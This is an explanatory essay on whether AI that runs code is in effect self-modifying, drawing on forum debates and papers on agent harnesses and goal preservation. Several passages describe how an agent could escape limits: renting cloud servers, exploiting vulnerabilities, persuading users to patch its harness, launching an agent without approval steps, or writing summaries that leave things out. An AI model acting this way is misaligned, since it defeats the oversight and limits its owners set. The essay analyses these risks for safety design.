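# Self-modifying AI and AI that writes and runs code: does the difference matter for safety?

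## What is self-modification, and how does it differ from writing and running code?

A self-modifying AI system can change the code, weights (the learned numbers in a neural network), instructions or goals that determine its own later behaviour. Writing and running code is a different ability, which lets a system affect files, networks or other programs as far as its permissions allow. AI coding assistants run code constantly, but their weights stay as the developer left them.

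People disagree about whether an AI system that is allowed to run any program it can write can also, in effect, rewrite itself. Those who think it can conclude that a rule against self-modification adds no safety to a system that already runs code. Their opponents reply that running a program and altering one's own code or goals are separate acts, and that engineers can permit the first and block the second. Both sides often use "self-modification" loosely, so it helps to begin with what computers do when they run a program.

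### Programs, data and interpreters

A program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out, and data is what the instructions work on. Whether a file is a program or data depends on how it is used. A file of Python code is data to the text editor that saves it, but a program to the Python interpreter. An interpreter is itself a program that reads the text of another program and carries out its instructions one by one. Running a new script doesn't change the interpreter's own code, but the computer may do something it has never done before.

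The Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has an endless tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each internal state and each symbol under the head, the table fixes what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. A universal Turing machine, as Aaronson explains in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, can simulate any other machine described on its input tape, and almost all of the complexity can be in that description. The universal machine's own rule table can therefore be short, and it stays the same whichever machine it simulates.

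A universal machine can calculate whatever any computer can calculate, but it can act only on its tape. What a real program can do to the world depends on its authority, which is what the operating system allows it to read, write, start or contact. A script that empties a folder when an administrator runs it will produce only an error message when run from a guest account, even though its calculations are the same.

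Theorists who study agents in general leave out files and permissions. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), an agent submits an action a(t) at each time step t, and its environment returns a percept e(t), which is what the agent then observes. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a function that takes a history and returns the next action. A utility function u represents the agent's goal by giving each history a score between 0 and 1. The total utility of a whole course of events is the sum of γ^(t−1) · u over all steps t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives earlier scores more weight.

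### A coding agent and its parts

A common kind of coding agent consists of a language model and the ordinary code around it, which engineers call the harness or the scaffold. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write such an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold, which they divide into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. *SIA* (2026) lists similar parts for an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b: the model, a system prompt, Python code that routes the model's tool calls, code that extracts an answer, and a grader.

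A user asks the example agent to fix a bug. The harness, a Python program, joins an instruction file, a memory file and the user's request into one text and sends it to the model. If the model's reply includes a command, the harness runs it in a shell, adds the output to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until a reply indicates that the task is finished. An external test suite then checks the repaired software, and the team uses the result to decide whether to keep the repair.

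The shell runs in a container, an isolated part of the computer with its own files. In the basic arrangement, the container holds the project and the memory file, and the shell can write to both. The harness, the instruction file and the test suite are outside the container, where the shell cannot reach them. The weights are on the model provider's server.

| Part | What it does | What a change to it would do |
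|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the text the model receives into the text it returns | Alter the model's skills and tendencies in every task at once |
| Harness | Builds the prompt, reads the output, runs commands, applies limits | Alter what the model sees and which actions it can take; one deleted line could remove a request for human approval |
| Instruction file | Gives standing orders in plain English | Alter the agent's aims and limits in all later sessions, with no change to any code |
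| Memory file | Carries notes from earlier sessions | Alter what the model takes as known when it starts work |
| Shell in a container | Runs the programs the model writes | Inside the container, alter the project and the workspace; at the container's wall, alter what every later program can touch |
| Test suite | Judges the finished work | Leave the agent as it is, but alter which of its products, or which versions of it, people keep |

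Commercial models normally have frozen weights, meaning that nothing an agent does can change them. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a developer may collect feedback and then train, evaluate and release a new version, but training and use remain separate, and a deployed model does not learn from the people who talk to it. Changes to the scaffold can still alter an agent's behaviour substantially, according to Ren and colleagues, and are usually faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights.

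Researchers disagree about where such an agent ends. *SIA* lists the grader among the agent's components, whereas the test suite here is external. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) places the Linux shell in the environment, along with the user. Some writers doubt that anyone can draw a line between the agent and its environment.

### Any change to the source code

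Under one strict definition, from an online debate about whether AI should be able to modify itself, a system is self-modifying if it can effectively make any change to its source code at any time.

The example agent does not qualify, since its shell cannot reach the harness or the weights. If its owners gave it write access to the harness and the instruction file, it could delete every limit they had set, but it still would not qualify because it could not reach the weights. A definition that puts both versions of the agent in the same class is of little use for safety. The word "can" is also ambiguous, as the person who proposed the definition admitted. An agent without write access might persuade its user to paste a patch into the harness, and the definition does not settle whether that agent "can" change its code.

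Taken literally, the definition may not cover any system. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, comes closest. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward. But Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, points out that the computer's basic operations, its hardware and ultimately the laws of physics always stay fixed.

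Self-modification also has a mathematical limit. Everitt and colleagues model it by giving each action two parts, one that affects the world and one that names the policy that will choose the next action. The names could be computer programs, which an interpreter turns into policies. The model deliberately overstates what an agent can do to itself, but even so, some policies have no name because there are always more policies than names.

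Schaul treats self-modification as a matter of degree. Systems differ in how much of themselves they can change and how much of their own workings they can observe. The example agent moves far along this scale when its owners give it access to its harness, which reflects the change in risk much better than a yes-or-no classification does.

### Any change to later behaviour

In the loosest definition, self-modification is any internal change that makes a system act differently afterwards. This includes learning a fact and even making a promise, since whoever has promised something will presumably act differently from then on. The example agent also modifies itself whenever it reads an error message and tries another command. Nobody can exempt a dangerous change from this definition by calling it "data", but a ban on self-modification would also ban learning.

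Researchers have narrowed it in two ways, with opposite results for the memory file.

One way to define self-modification is to count only lasting changes. Ren and colleagues separate an agent's configuration, meaning its weights and scaffold, from its execution state, such as intermediate plans and short-term working memory, which the system usually discards after the task. Gao and colleagues set three conditions for a "self-evolving" agent: its updates must come from experience, they must have a persistent effect on its policy, and it must have some means of exploring or learning on its own initiative. The error message does not count under either account. A lesson the agent writes into its memory file, which the harness loads into every later session, is a lasting change to the agent.

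The other way is to ask whether the policy itself has changed. For Everitt and colleagues, a policy takes the entire history as its input, so an agent can act differently on Monday and Tuesday while following a single policy. They apply this to Q-learning and SARSA, two standard learning algorithms that revise their choices as they gain experience, and conclude that neither modifies its policy. By the same reasoning, the example agent's note is only a product of its history, and writing it is not self-modification, provided that fixed weights and a fixed harness govern when the agent writes notes and how it uses them.

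The disagreement comes from the word "policy". Gao and colleagues count the prompt and the memory as part of the policy, so adding a note to memory creates a new policy. Everitt and colleagues define the policy over everything that has happened, so the note is a possible result of the existing policy, not a change to it. Neither usage is wrong, but the claim that an agent "cannot change its policy" is unclear unless the reader knows which definition the speaker is using.

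### A change to the rules, and the case of the calculator

A definition between these extremes separates a system's rules from the state it stores under those rules, and counts only changes to the rules as self-modification. One proposal for a non-self-modifying AI uses this distinction. The system can revise its database of beliefs, but it cannot change its thinking algorithm or its decision algorithm. The goal is part of the decision algorithm, so the system cannot change it either.

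The best-known test case for what counts as self-modification is a calculator. It came up in the discussion below Yudkowsky's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), which concerns agents that create other agents and the difficulty of proving that the new agents will keep the original agents' goals. One reader remarked that even a calculator could be called self-modifying, though the label would be of little use. Another asked why a calculator shouldn't count, since it changes internally when someone presses its keys, yet never faces the problem the post describes.

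The commenter's answer relied on Turing machines. A machine with a fixed transition table (the table of rules described above) passes through many states as it runs, but the table already covers all of them, and no new rule appears. A calculator that stores 0.7734 treats it like any other number. Tetris redraws its blocks without changing its rules. A fault might put such a device into an unforeseen state, but the commenter did not count an accident as self-modification.

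On this account, the example agent is like a calculator when it notes that the project uses Python 3.12, whereas editing the harness would change the rules.

The same commenter called the universal Turing machine a prime example of a machine that modifies itself, because it takes its table from the tape. Someone replied that a universal machine, like any Turing machine, has a fixed table of its own and only imitates the machine on its tape. It could also imitate a machine whose table varies, and that imitated machine would be self-modifying in a deeper sense. The respondent saw no obvious way to turn this into a formal definition, because one can replace the imitated machine with a second universal machine, which has a fixed table and in turn imitates a machine with a variable one, and so on without end.

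Whether something in a computer counts as a "rule" or as "state" depends on the level of description. When a Python script rewites itself, the script's rules change, but those of the interpreter and the processor do not. Someone looking for self-modification may therefore find it often in the script but will never find it in the processor. The distinction becomes definite once people name the part they mean, such as a particular harness or instruction file. Engineers can do that for an actual agent, and it is all they need to set permissions.

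Unlike the calculator, a language model may follow a sentence from either its instruction file or its memory file, because the harness pastes both into the prompt as text. Suppose the agent writes in its memory file, "When time is short, skip the tests." The harness stores this like any other line, but in later sessions it can act as a rule. Schaul defines self-modification as actions that change an agent's own internals and do more than influence its input stream. The memory file is hard to classify under this definition because it is both a lasting part of the agent and part of the model's input.

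Asking what a stored text does is more practical. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) defines self-modification as altering the components that govern an agent's own learning and decision-making. The five components are what the agent can represent, how it updates, which changes to itself it accepts, its internal state or memory, and its reward or utility interface. By this standard, a note that the tests take four minutes is a record, but the line about skipping them is an instruction, so an agent that writes it has modified itself without touching any code.

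Records and instructions cannot always be kept separate, because a change to a record can change what an instruction does. The person who proposed the unchangeable goal conceded that a goal makes sense only given certain beliefs, and that the system can revise its beliefs. If the instruction file forbids changes to the live system, but a note in memory wrongly describes a folder of live files as an old copy, the instruction no longer protects that folder, even though its wording is the same.

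### Calculating, running and overwriting

Arguments about self-modification often slide between three abilities, which the example agent makes it possible to hold apart.

Arbitrary calculation means computing any function and returning the result to the model as text, with no other effect on the machine or the world. The agent might factor a large number or simulate another program step by step.

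Running code also lets an AI edit the project, install a package, stop another process or open a network connection, within the permissions the code has. One participant in the online debate said that someone who can run arbitrary code, unlike someone who can only calculate, can alter the other calculations on the same machine.

An agent can overwrite only the parts of itself that it has write access to. Agents usually do this by running code, but an agent can have either ability without the other. The example agent can run any program in its container but cannot change its harness. Another agent might have no shell, only a tool that replaces its instruction file, and it could modify itself without running a program of its own.

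Permissions separate self-modification from writing and running code, but people dispute how much that separation matters. A commenter in the forum discussion *we need to revisit ai rewriting its source code* classes self-modification as a special case of arbitrary code execution, in which a system runs an altered version of itself. If that is correct, an agent may not need to change its harness to escape the limits written there.

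## Is a system that can run any program already self-modifying?

A system that can run any program can't always modify itself, but with broad enough permissions and enough computing power, the difference disappears. The case for treating the two abilities as equivalent comes mostly from short exchanges on web forums. For example, the remark that self-modification is a special case of running code comes from a comment on ryan_b's post *we need to revisit ai rewriting its source code* (27 December 2019). Nobody in these exchanges ran an experiment, so the argument can only be judged by its reasoning.

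### The argument, premise by premise

In the online debate about whether AI should be able to modify itself, one participant claimed that a sufficiently powerful AI always can, because it can write a completely different program, run it and then "turn itself off". An AI whose designers let it change only a database of reasoning methods might do this if it concluded that the arrangement wasted processing power.

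Another participant wondered what it could mean for an AI to turn itself off if it has no access to the machine it runs on, and proposed a version that assumes less. In this version, the AI writes the other program and commits itself to simulating it whenever this seems reasonable. The participant granted that the simulation might be slower than real self-modification, but thought it would probably lead to much the same problems.

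Put together, the two versions give this argument:

1. A universal machine can run any program, provided it has a description of the program and enough time and memory. A system that can run arbitrary code is such a machine.
2. The system can write the description of a different agent, which may have other rules or another goal.
3. The system can run that agent, either as a separate program or by simulating it step by step.
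4. The system can hand over to the new agent, either by shutting itself down or by committing itself to act on whatever the new agent returns.
5. After the handover, the new agent's choices reach the world just as the old agent's choices did.

A system that can run any program can therefore come to behave like any program. If an engineer forbids it to edit its own code, it can still change its behaviour by running other programs.

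The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true. Universality is a mathematical result that goes back to the machine Alan Turing described in 1936. But whether a system can write another agent, run it, hand control to it and pass its choices on to the world depends on the system.

The commenter on *we need to revisit ai rewriting its source code* named two ways an AI could run its new program even if it lacked permission. It could use the internet, for instance by paying Amazon's cloud service to host the altered copy, or it could exploit a security vulnerability. The commenter added that security researchers have long studied how to prevent unauthorised code execution and still find new vulnerabilities every year.

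Calling self-modification a "special case" of running code does not imply that every system that runs code can rewrite itself. Most code that an agent runs cannot overwrite the agent's harness. Whether a system can rewrite itself also depends on which files, machines and accounts its code can reach.

### A fixed program that obeys a file

For some very simple programs the argument is entirely correct. Here is one, in seven lines that never change:

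```
repeat forever:
    situation = observe()
    plan = read("plan.txt")
    action = run(plan, situation)
    carry_out(action)
    if idle(situation):
        write("plan.txt", new_plan(situation))
```

The `run` command interprets whatever program is in plan.txt. Suppose that on Monday the file holds a program that sorts incoming letters by date. That night no letters arrive, and the last line replaces the file's contents with a program that shreds letters from unknown senders. On Tuesday the machine shreds letters, even though the seven lines are the same as they were on Monday.

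Let s be the situation, p the text in the file and U the interpreter, so that the action is U(p, s). Take any computable rule π for choosing actions, and let p\* be a program that computes it. Once p\* is in the file, U(p\*, s) = π(s) for every s, so the seven lines follow π. Protecting the seven lines but leaving plan.txt open would be pointless, because the instructions that determine the machine's behaviour are in the file. The machine modifies itself in the ordinary sense, although its main program stays the same.

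Small edits to the loop take this power away. If `carry_out(action)` becomes `show(action)`, the file can still hold any program, but the machine only displays what that program would have done. If the line becomes `if permitted(action): carry_out(action)`, the machine can behave like any program whose actions all pass the test, but no other program. If the engineer deletes the last two lines, only people can change the plan, and the loop becomes an ordinary interpreter like Python.

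Even in its original form, the loop does not give the new program full control. The last line is still part of the original program, which can overwrite the new one the next time the machine is idle. The new program has full control only if `new_plan` always leaves it in place or if it can stop the loop.

The coding agent resembles this machine because its fixed harness loads a memory file that the agent can write. However, the model does not execute this file as `run` executes plan.txt; its weights determine how it responds to the text. The note "skip the tests" may change what the agent does or have no effect. The agent can therefore change its behaviour in many ways by writing to the file, but only to behaviour that the frozen weights can produce in response to some text.

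### Calculating a change and making it

In the comments on Yudkowsky's June 2013 *tiling agents* post, a participant described a shorter form of the equivalence argument. On this view, a really smart AI must be able to make arbitrary calculations, and anything that can make arbitrary calculations has no restrictions, so a really smart AI is in effect self-modifying. The participant answered the argument by distinguishing calculating from running code.

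Suppose the coding agent's harness contains a line that requires a person's approval before any file is deleted, and the agent has a copy of the harness's source code. With only a calculating tool, the agent can remove the line from its copy and work out what the altered harness would do, but the real harness, running elsewhere, still requires approval. If the agent has a shell with write access to the real file, it can make the same edit there, and after its next start the harness will no longer require approval. Both edits involve the same calculation, but only the second changes a file that the computer will later run.

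The same participant saw this as a way to protect an AI from its own mistakes. An AI might come to believe it should overwrite all its beliefs with the digits of pi. If it can calculate the digits but can't write them over its beliefs, the mistake does no harm. The participant conceded that the restrictions that keep an AI from breaking itself might also keep it from becoming really smart.

An agent that runs code can change much more than its own files. The post *we need to revisit ai rewriting its source code*, by ryan_b, describes two tools that show this. The Berkeley Packet Filter began as a way to filter network traffic, but programmers can now use it to run their own code inside the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and so change how the kernel works. Cassette.jl, a package for the programming language Julia, lets them add behaviour to the compiler, which translates a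 program for the processor while the program runs. Both tools work on existing software that was not designed for them. According to the post, a program can now modify itself, the way it is compiled and the environment that runs it.

One reader of the post pointed out that self-modifying code is about as old as the digital computer. Ryan_b answered that it had long been possible but had only recently become practical, because programmers now had good tools and commercial uses for it. But access to these tools still depends on permissions. Normally, only an administrator can load a BPF program into the kernel. Only a system that runs code as an administrator comes close to meeting the equivalence argument's assumptions.

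The distinction between calculating and running therefore matters less than what the running code can affect. Inside its container, the coding agent can stop processes, replace tools and alter other calculations. As long as the isolation holds and the container has no network connection, these actions can affect the outside only through text or files that someone may choose to use, so an outsider can treat the whole container as a large calculator.

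### The web page and the browser

The person who proposed a non-self-modifying AI answered the equivalence argument with an analogy to web pages. By the same reasoning, any sufficiently powerful web page can modify the browser that displays it by writing a new browser from scratch, running it and turning itself off. Web pages don't normally do this, even though many contain programs in JavaScript, a language in which one can write any program.

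According to the proposer, a page that is allowed to start new processes on the computer can install and launch another browser, but it doesn't need that privilege. A page that can only calculate can simulate a browser, but the proposer held that a person at the computer can always tell that the simulation is fake.

A web page can simulate a browser, with its own address bar, buttons and bookmarks, inside the page's part of the real browser's window. However faithful the simulation is, it has only the page's permissions. To fetch something from the internet, it has to go through the real browser, which applies its usual restrictions. Drawing a picture of a password manager doesn't let the page read the passwords stored in the real browser.

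Another participant disputed the claim that a person can always spot the fake. Most people know little about how computers work, and phishing sites already fool them with far cruder imitations of login pages for banks and other services. A page also doesn't need permission to start a process if it can persuade its visitor to start one, and existing pages do persuade people to download and run programs.

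The proposer replied that AI researchers are not typical users and can learn to tell an AI's output from that of a trusted program or, if necessary, not to look at the AI's output at all. Someone then asked what the point of a program was if nobody looked at its output.

The objection is right about users, but the technical part of the analogy still holds, because a simulated browser doesn't become the real one when it fools somebody. The page can still affect the world through a visitor who is fooled. A visitor who types a password into the fake login box gives the page something the real browser would have withheld.

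Similarly, a coding agent that persuades its user to patch the harness has brought about a change that its programs could not make. One participant in the debate remarked that no Java program had ever convinced a person to edit the file that sets its security permissions, and that this would be a good way out of a sandbox. Those Java programs were not built to converse with their users, but language models are, so their designers have to treat the user's permissions as something the model may be able to reach.

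### Who controls the output

The proposer made one large concession. For an AI with complete control over its inputs and outputs, a ban on self-modification would be pointless.

If an AI controls how all its observations are used and everything it outputs, it can feed the observations to a simulated agent and output that agent's answers unaltered. An outside observer could not distinguish this from a system that had replaced its own code, except perhaps by its speed. The proposer responded by putting some of the outputs outside the AI's control.

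In the proposer's example, a researcher asks for the probability that the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, is true. In one design, the AI receives the question and chooses its reply. In the other, the researcher types a formal query, and the surrounding program looks up the probability in the AI's belief database and prints it. The AI can't lie in the second design unless it changes or sabotages its own beliefs. If its database holds 0.9, the query returns 0.9, even if the AI is simulating another agent that would have answered 0.2.

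Another participant objected that an AI that controls its memory also controls its beliefs, and could delete entries it did not want a researcher to find. The proposer replied that the AI would be tightly restricted in what it could do to itself, and probably couldn't delete entries arbitrarily. The design therefore needs to protect the AI's memory as well as its code.

Direct queries can also mislead a researcher if the AI acts on the advice of an agent it is simulating. The simulated agent's beliefs are in the simulation's working data, where a query to the AI's belief database won't find them. The researcher would get a truthful report of the AI's own beliefs while the simulated agent chose the actions. Direct queries therefore help with safety only if the beliefs they report guide what the system does.

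A language model has no table of beliefs that a program could look up, but we can still distinguish outputs the AI chooses from outputs the surrounding program produces. When the coding agent finishes a task, the model writes a summary of what it did, and it can leave things out. The harness can also log every command the agent ran, and the model can't alter that log unless it can write to the harness or the log file. A user who relies on the summary alone gives the model more control over its output than necessary.

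### Whether a fixed rule can prevent the handover

The non-self-modifying design was also meant to stop the AI from simply handing all its tasks to a new AI. A permanent rule makes the AI consider its alternatives and choose the one with the highest rating. The AI could still write a new AI, but to hand over its tasks, it would have to bring about a situation in which the new AI's choice always had the highest rating. The proposer added that the rule would be useless unless the rating system was permanent too.

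A fixed rule of this kind may do little while the two AIs agree. Suppose the AI asks its new program for advice before every action, and the advice always gets the highest rating. The AI then does everything the new program recommends, even though it never formally handed over control. The rule has an effect only when the rating system marks down a recommendation. If the new program understands the situation better than the rating system does, it may be able to present a harmful action in a way that earns a high rating.

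Critics in the debate thought the rule would limit the AI too much. One argued that an AI would be much less intelligent if it couldn't learn to trust a process that had worked well in the past. The proposer accepted the point and suggested that the AI could delegate to another AI while running checks that it couldn't switch off, but admitted that the idea was starting to feel like a pipe dream. Such checks would raise the problem of trusting a successor more capable than its builder. Another participant said that making something permanent is much harder than talking about it.

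### Programs that the system thinks with

The most serious reply to the proposer concerns how an AI learns. The non-self-modifying AI was supposed to become more intelligent by adding useful reasoning methods to a database while its code stayed fixed. The database would accept a method like "estimate the probability of P and, if it is at least 90%, estimate the probability of Q given P", but reject one like "set the probability of P to 0".

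One participant called this point intractable. They argued that any artificial general intelligence (an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) smart enough to be a concern must be able to write code that it later uses to think. Its store of knowledge and skills would have to be a Turing-complete programming language, one in which it can write any program. As the store grew, its fragments would interact in increasingly complicated ways, until nobody could predict how the whole would behave. A program within it might start to act like a separate mind with its own goals.

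For this participant, a rule that the AI must not change its goal system was therefore only another way of saying "put the AI in a box". Boxing means confining a system that one does not trust. The reasoning is easier to follow in an example:

1. An AI has a goal in a file that it can't change, and a fixed rule that it must choose the option that serves the goal best.
2. To find out which option that is, the AI uses an estimating method that it wrote itself and stored among its skills.
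3. The method is faulty, or serves some other goal, and reports that a harmful option serves the official goal best.
4. The fixed rule selects the harmful option, and the goal file is still exactly as the designers left it.

To prevent this, the designers would have to check the estimating method, every method it uses directly or indirectly, and every later addition that could affect any of them. Protecting one file would therefore require controlling everything the stored programs can do.

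The proposer suggested a filter that would reject all invalid changes, just as a proof verifier rejects invalid proofs. A proof verifier checks whether each line of a mathematical proof follows from earlier lines by an accepted rule. The program can be short and reliable because it does not have to find the proof itself. The other participant answered that a filter for an AI's skills would have to judge each fragment of code in combination with every other fragment the AI would ever write. The participant called this a harder version of building a secure browser or a sandbox for Java programs, which nobody had managed without constantly patching against human hackers.

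A theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 limits what any filter can do. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no program can correctly decide in every case whether a given program has it. A filter must therefore reject some harmless methods, accept some harmful ones, or sometimes fail to decide. Like the proof verifier, a filter could accept only methods that come with a proof of safety. Designers would first need to define "safe" precisely, and the AI would lose every useful method that nobody could prove safe.

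Leaving programs out of the database may not solve the problem either, because a system with no command for running programs may still be able to run them. Security researchers have shown that an attacker can assemble a complete programming language out of fragments of an ordinary code library. One participant mentioned this to show that fixed, hand-written code can do far more than its authors intended. Someone in a related discussion imagined an AI that used its database as memory and its belief updates as logic gates. The permitted method about P and Q is already close to a logic gate, since its result depends on a condition.

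However, an accidental computer of this sort would only calculate. Its results would leave the system through the same channels as before, under the same limits. It would become dangerous if the AI used the results to choose its actions, as happens with the estimating method in the example.

The participant in the debate asserted but did not show that an advanced AI must store programs it thinks with, and that fixed, hand-written algorithms working on passive data could not reach human-level intelligence. Today's language models do a great deal of skilled work without rewriting how they think, since their weights stay fixed during use. But training produced those weights, so the models don't refute the claim about hand-written algorithms. They do suggest that much of the learning can take place before deployment, under the developer's control. Many developers nevertheless let agents keep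 a library of scripts between tasks, which brings back part of the problem.

### What a language model would have to copy

The people in these debates mostly pictured an AI that consisted entirely of its source code. But in an agent built on a language model, the harness may be a few thousand lines of ordinary code, while most of the agent's ability is in the weights. The agent can write a new harness in minutes, but it cannot write new weights that way. A universal machine needs an agent's description to run it, and for an agent built on a language model, that description includes the weights.

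The open model gpt-oss-120b has, as its name indicates, about 120 billion weights. At four bits each they take up some 60 gigabytes, whereas a script that an agent writes in a single reply is usually a few kilobytes long. An agent that wants to create another of comparable ability has three ways to get the missing part:

- It can copy a set of weights. Those of a commercial model are normally out of the agent's reach. Those of an open model are free to download, but the agent needs a network connection and a computer with enough memory to run them at a useful speed.
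- It can call a model service. A few dozen lines of code are enough for a new harness that sends its prompts to a company's model over the internet. The agent needs a network connection and a key, which is a password for programs, and someone has to pay. The company can also see the requests and cut them off.
- It can train a model. Adjusting an existing open model takes much less computing power than training one from nothing, but either way the agent needs data, suitable hardware and time.

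The forum commenter's idea of paying Amazon to run a modified copy has similar requirements. A program that consisted entirely of its source code could rent a server and upload itself. A language model agent would need a means of payment and also either a copy of its weights or a key to a service.

For this kind of agent, it is not feasible for the model to do without any of this and simulate the other agent in its own text, as the weaker version of the equivalence argument proposes. The participant who suggested simulation allowed that it might be slower, but the difference is enormous. A model that uses 120 billion weights for each token (a word or part of a word) does roughly 240 billion additions and multiplications to produce one. Another model working through these in writing, at one operation per token and 50 tokens a second, would need about 150 years to produce the first token of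 the simulated model's reply. It would also need access to the 120 billion weights and would have to make no mistakes.

A language model can, however, play a different agent without calculating each step of another program. If prompted to act as a ruthless negotiator with no interest in honesty, it may do so without any change to its weights. The coding agent could put such a prompt in its memory file, or send it to a second copy of the model through a service. Either would take few resources. The new agent would have different instructions and perhaps a harness with no approval step, but it would keep the underlying model's knowledge and trained tendencies, including any habit of refusing harmful requests.

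For language model agents, then, the equivalence argument supports a weaker conclusion. An agent's later behaviour can become anything that the models it can access will do under some prompt and harness. That range is much narrower than the behaviour of all possible programs, but it includes agents without the original harness's limits.

### Which premise fails for which system

| System | Premise that fails | What the system can still do |
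|---|---|---|
| The seven-line loop with plan.txt | None, if the old program leaves the new plan in place | Behave like any program that its computer can run |
| A web page that may only calculate | The simulated browser's choices do not reach the world with the real browser's authority | Deceive the visitor or persuade them to run something |
| An AI with a permanent decision rule and rating system | It cannot hand over to another agent outright | Follow another agent's advice whenever the ratings favour it |
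| A language model whose only tool is a calculator | It cannot run a comparable agent, and only its text reaches the world | Persuade its reader |
| The coding agent in a container without a network connection | It cannot supply the weights of a comparable agent, and its programs stop at the container's wall | Change its workspace and its memory file, and persuade its user |
| The same agent with a network connection and a key to a model service | It cannot create any agent whatever, only those that the service's models can play | Start an agent with new instructions and no approval step |
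| An agent that can write to its own harness and weights and has the hardware to run them | None of practical importance | Replace itself, with or without a separate program |

The two versions of the coding agent in the table may have the same model, harness and container, but one also has a network connection and an API key. An owner might add both for a harmless reason, such as to let the agent test a program that uses a language model, without thinking of it as permission to self-modify. The agent still couldn't edit its harness, but it could start another agent that ran without one of the harness's limits.

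These premises all concern what a system can do. The participant who first made the argument in the online debate also suggested a motive, that the AI might want to use its processing power more efficiently. An agent that can become a different agent would still need a reason to do so, and if it judges the change by its present goals, it may have a strong reason to keep them.

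## Does the ability to change its own code lead a system to change its goals?

Writing code doesn't by itself change what the writer is trying to achieve. A programmer who writes a chess program for a customer doesn't start to care about winning at chess. Writing and running a script to sort files doesn't change the coding agent's weights or instructions.

One reply to worries about self-modification is that an agent can change its abilities without changing its goals. Its abilities determine what it can do, and its goals determine which of those things it does. A faster search routine or a new tool changes only its abilities, so an agent could rewrite almost all of its code and still pursue its original goal.

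The reply shows that a goal can survive a rewrite. But the goal must be stored somewhere in the machine, and an agent that can write to that place can change the goal. Whether the agent would do so depends on how it compares its options.

### Why an agent might protect its goals

An agent that garbles its own description of its goals may work against its original goals for the rest of its existence. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) called this a disaster from the agent's current point of view, and expected intelligent systems to study any change to themselves carefully before making it.

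Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes an agent that loves books. A random fault, or a suggestion from a malicious agent, might give it the goal of burning them. The agent still loves books when the suggestion arrives, so it will refuse if it can foresee that accepting would lead it to burn them.

The same reasoning gives the agent a motive to rewrite the rest of its code. A more efficient algorithm is very valuable because it helps with the present goal at every later step. Later versions of the agent will also have reason to improve themselves, and they may misinterpret a goal that the designers left implicit in a complicated algorithm. Omohundro therefore expected a self-improving system to write its goals out explicitly and then protect them. On this account, an agent can readily change its code while strongly resisting changes to its goals.

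Omohundro allowed three exceptions. First, a goal can refer to itself. An agent that wants its stored utility function to have the value zero for as long as possible should overwrite that function. Second, an agent short of memory might delete parts of its goals that it never expects to need. Third, in an exception Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, an agent might deter threats by giving itself a real desire for revenge, even revenge that would set back its other goals, and letting its rivals see the change. Rivals who believe it will take revenge will leave it alone.

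In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler reject the argument for goal preservation altogether. They argue that rationality about means requires an agent to take suitable steps towards the goals it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so dropping it doesn't violate this requirement. A reader in an online discussion of the paper replied that this was a dispute about the word "goal". If an entity cares about an outcome the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, the reader would call that outcome its goal, and would fear the entity if that goal conflicted with human values.

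The philosophers' objection counts against the claim that every rational agent must preserve its goals. It applies less to a machine that scores every possible action, including changing its goal, by the expected effect on its current goal. Such a machine would give dropping that goal a low score, because it still uses the goal to judge the change. Omohundro's conclusion therefore depends on how an agent evaluates its actions.

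### Three ways to value a change

Everitt and colleagues formalized Omohundro's argument and found that it holds for one kind of agent and fails for two others. In their model, every action has one part that affects the world and another that sets the policy for the next step. In another version, the second part sets the next utility function instead, and the agent then chooses the best actions according to that function.

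The model assumes that utility functions and beliefs depend only on what happens in the world, so an agent neither gains nor loses utility just by changing itself. The environment can't react to the change either, which rules out Shulman's case, where a rival can see the agent's new desire for revenge.

Let h₁ be the history up to the end of step 1, h₂ the history up to the end of step 2, and so on. Let u₁ be the agent's original utility function, and u₂, u₃ and the rest the functions in force at later steps. E stands for the average over all the futures the agent considers possible, weighted by their probability. At step 1, the three kinds of agent try to maximise these quantities:

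| Agent | Value of an action | Policy it expects to choose its later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u₂(h₁) + γ·u₃(h₂) + γ²·u₄(h₃) + …] | Its present policy, though the result is the same if it expects the new one |
| Ignorant | E[u₁(h₁) + γ·u₁(h₂) + γ²·u₁(h₃) + …] | Its present policy, whatever changes it makes |
| Realistic | E[u₁(h₁) + γ·u₁(h₂) + γ²·u₁(h₃) + …] | Whichever policy its changes put in force |

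A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment, so it can raise the value of its future by choosing an easier goal. If it adopts a utility function that gives every history a score of 1, the value of its future becomes 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No plan can be worth more, since no score is higher than 1. Theorem 14 of Everitt and colleagues states that always making this change is optimal for a hedonistic agent, whatever else it does in the world.

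An ignorant agent judges the future by its present goal but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions. If two policies, π and π′, differ only in which next policy they name after a certain history, then V(π) = V(π′), where V is the value as the agent calculates it (Theorem 15). The agent therefore has no preference between them and may pick either, even if one names a policy that wrecks the agent. Designers are likely to build such an agent if they picture it as separate from the world and unable to affect its own workings.

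A realistic agent also judges the future by its present goal, but takes account of how its changes will affect its later actions. Let Q(h, a) be the expected discounted utility, measured by u₁, of taking action a after history h. If the initial policy π₁ is optimal, Theorem 16 states that every later policy πₜ satisfies

Q(h, πₜ(h)) = Q(h, π₁(h))

for every history h that the agent actually reaches. By the standard of the original goal, the later policies do exactly as well as the first one would have done in their place.

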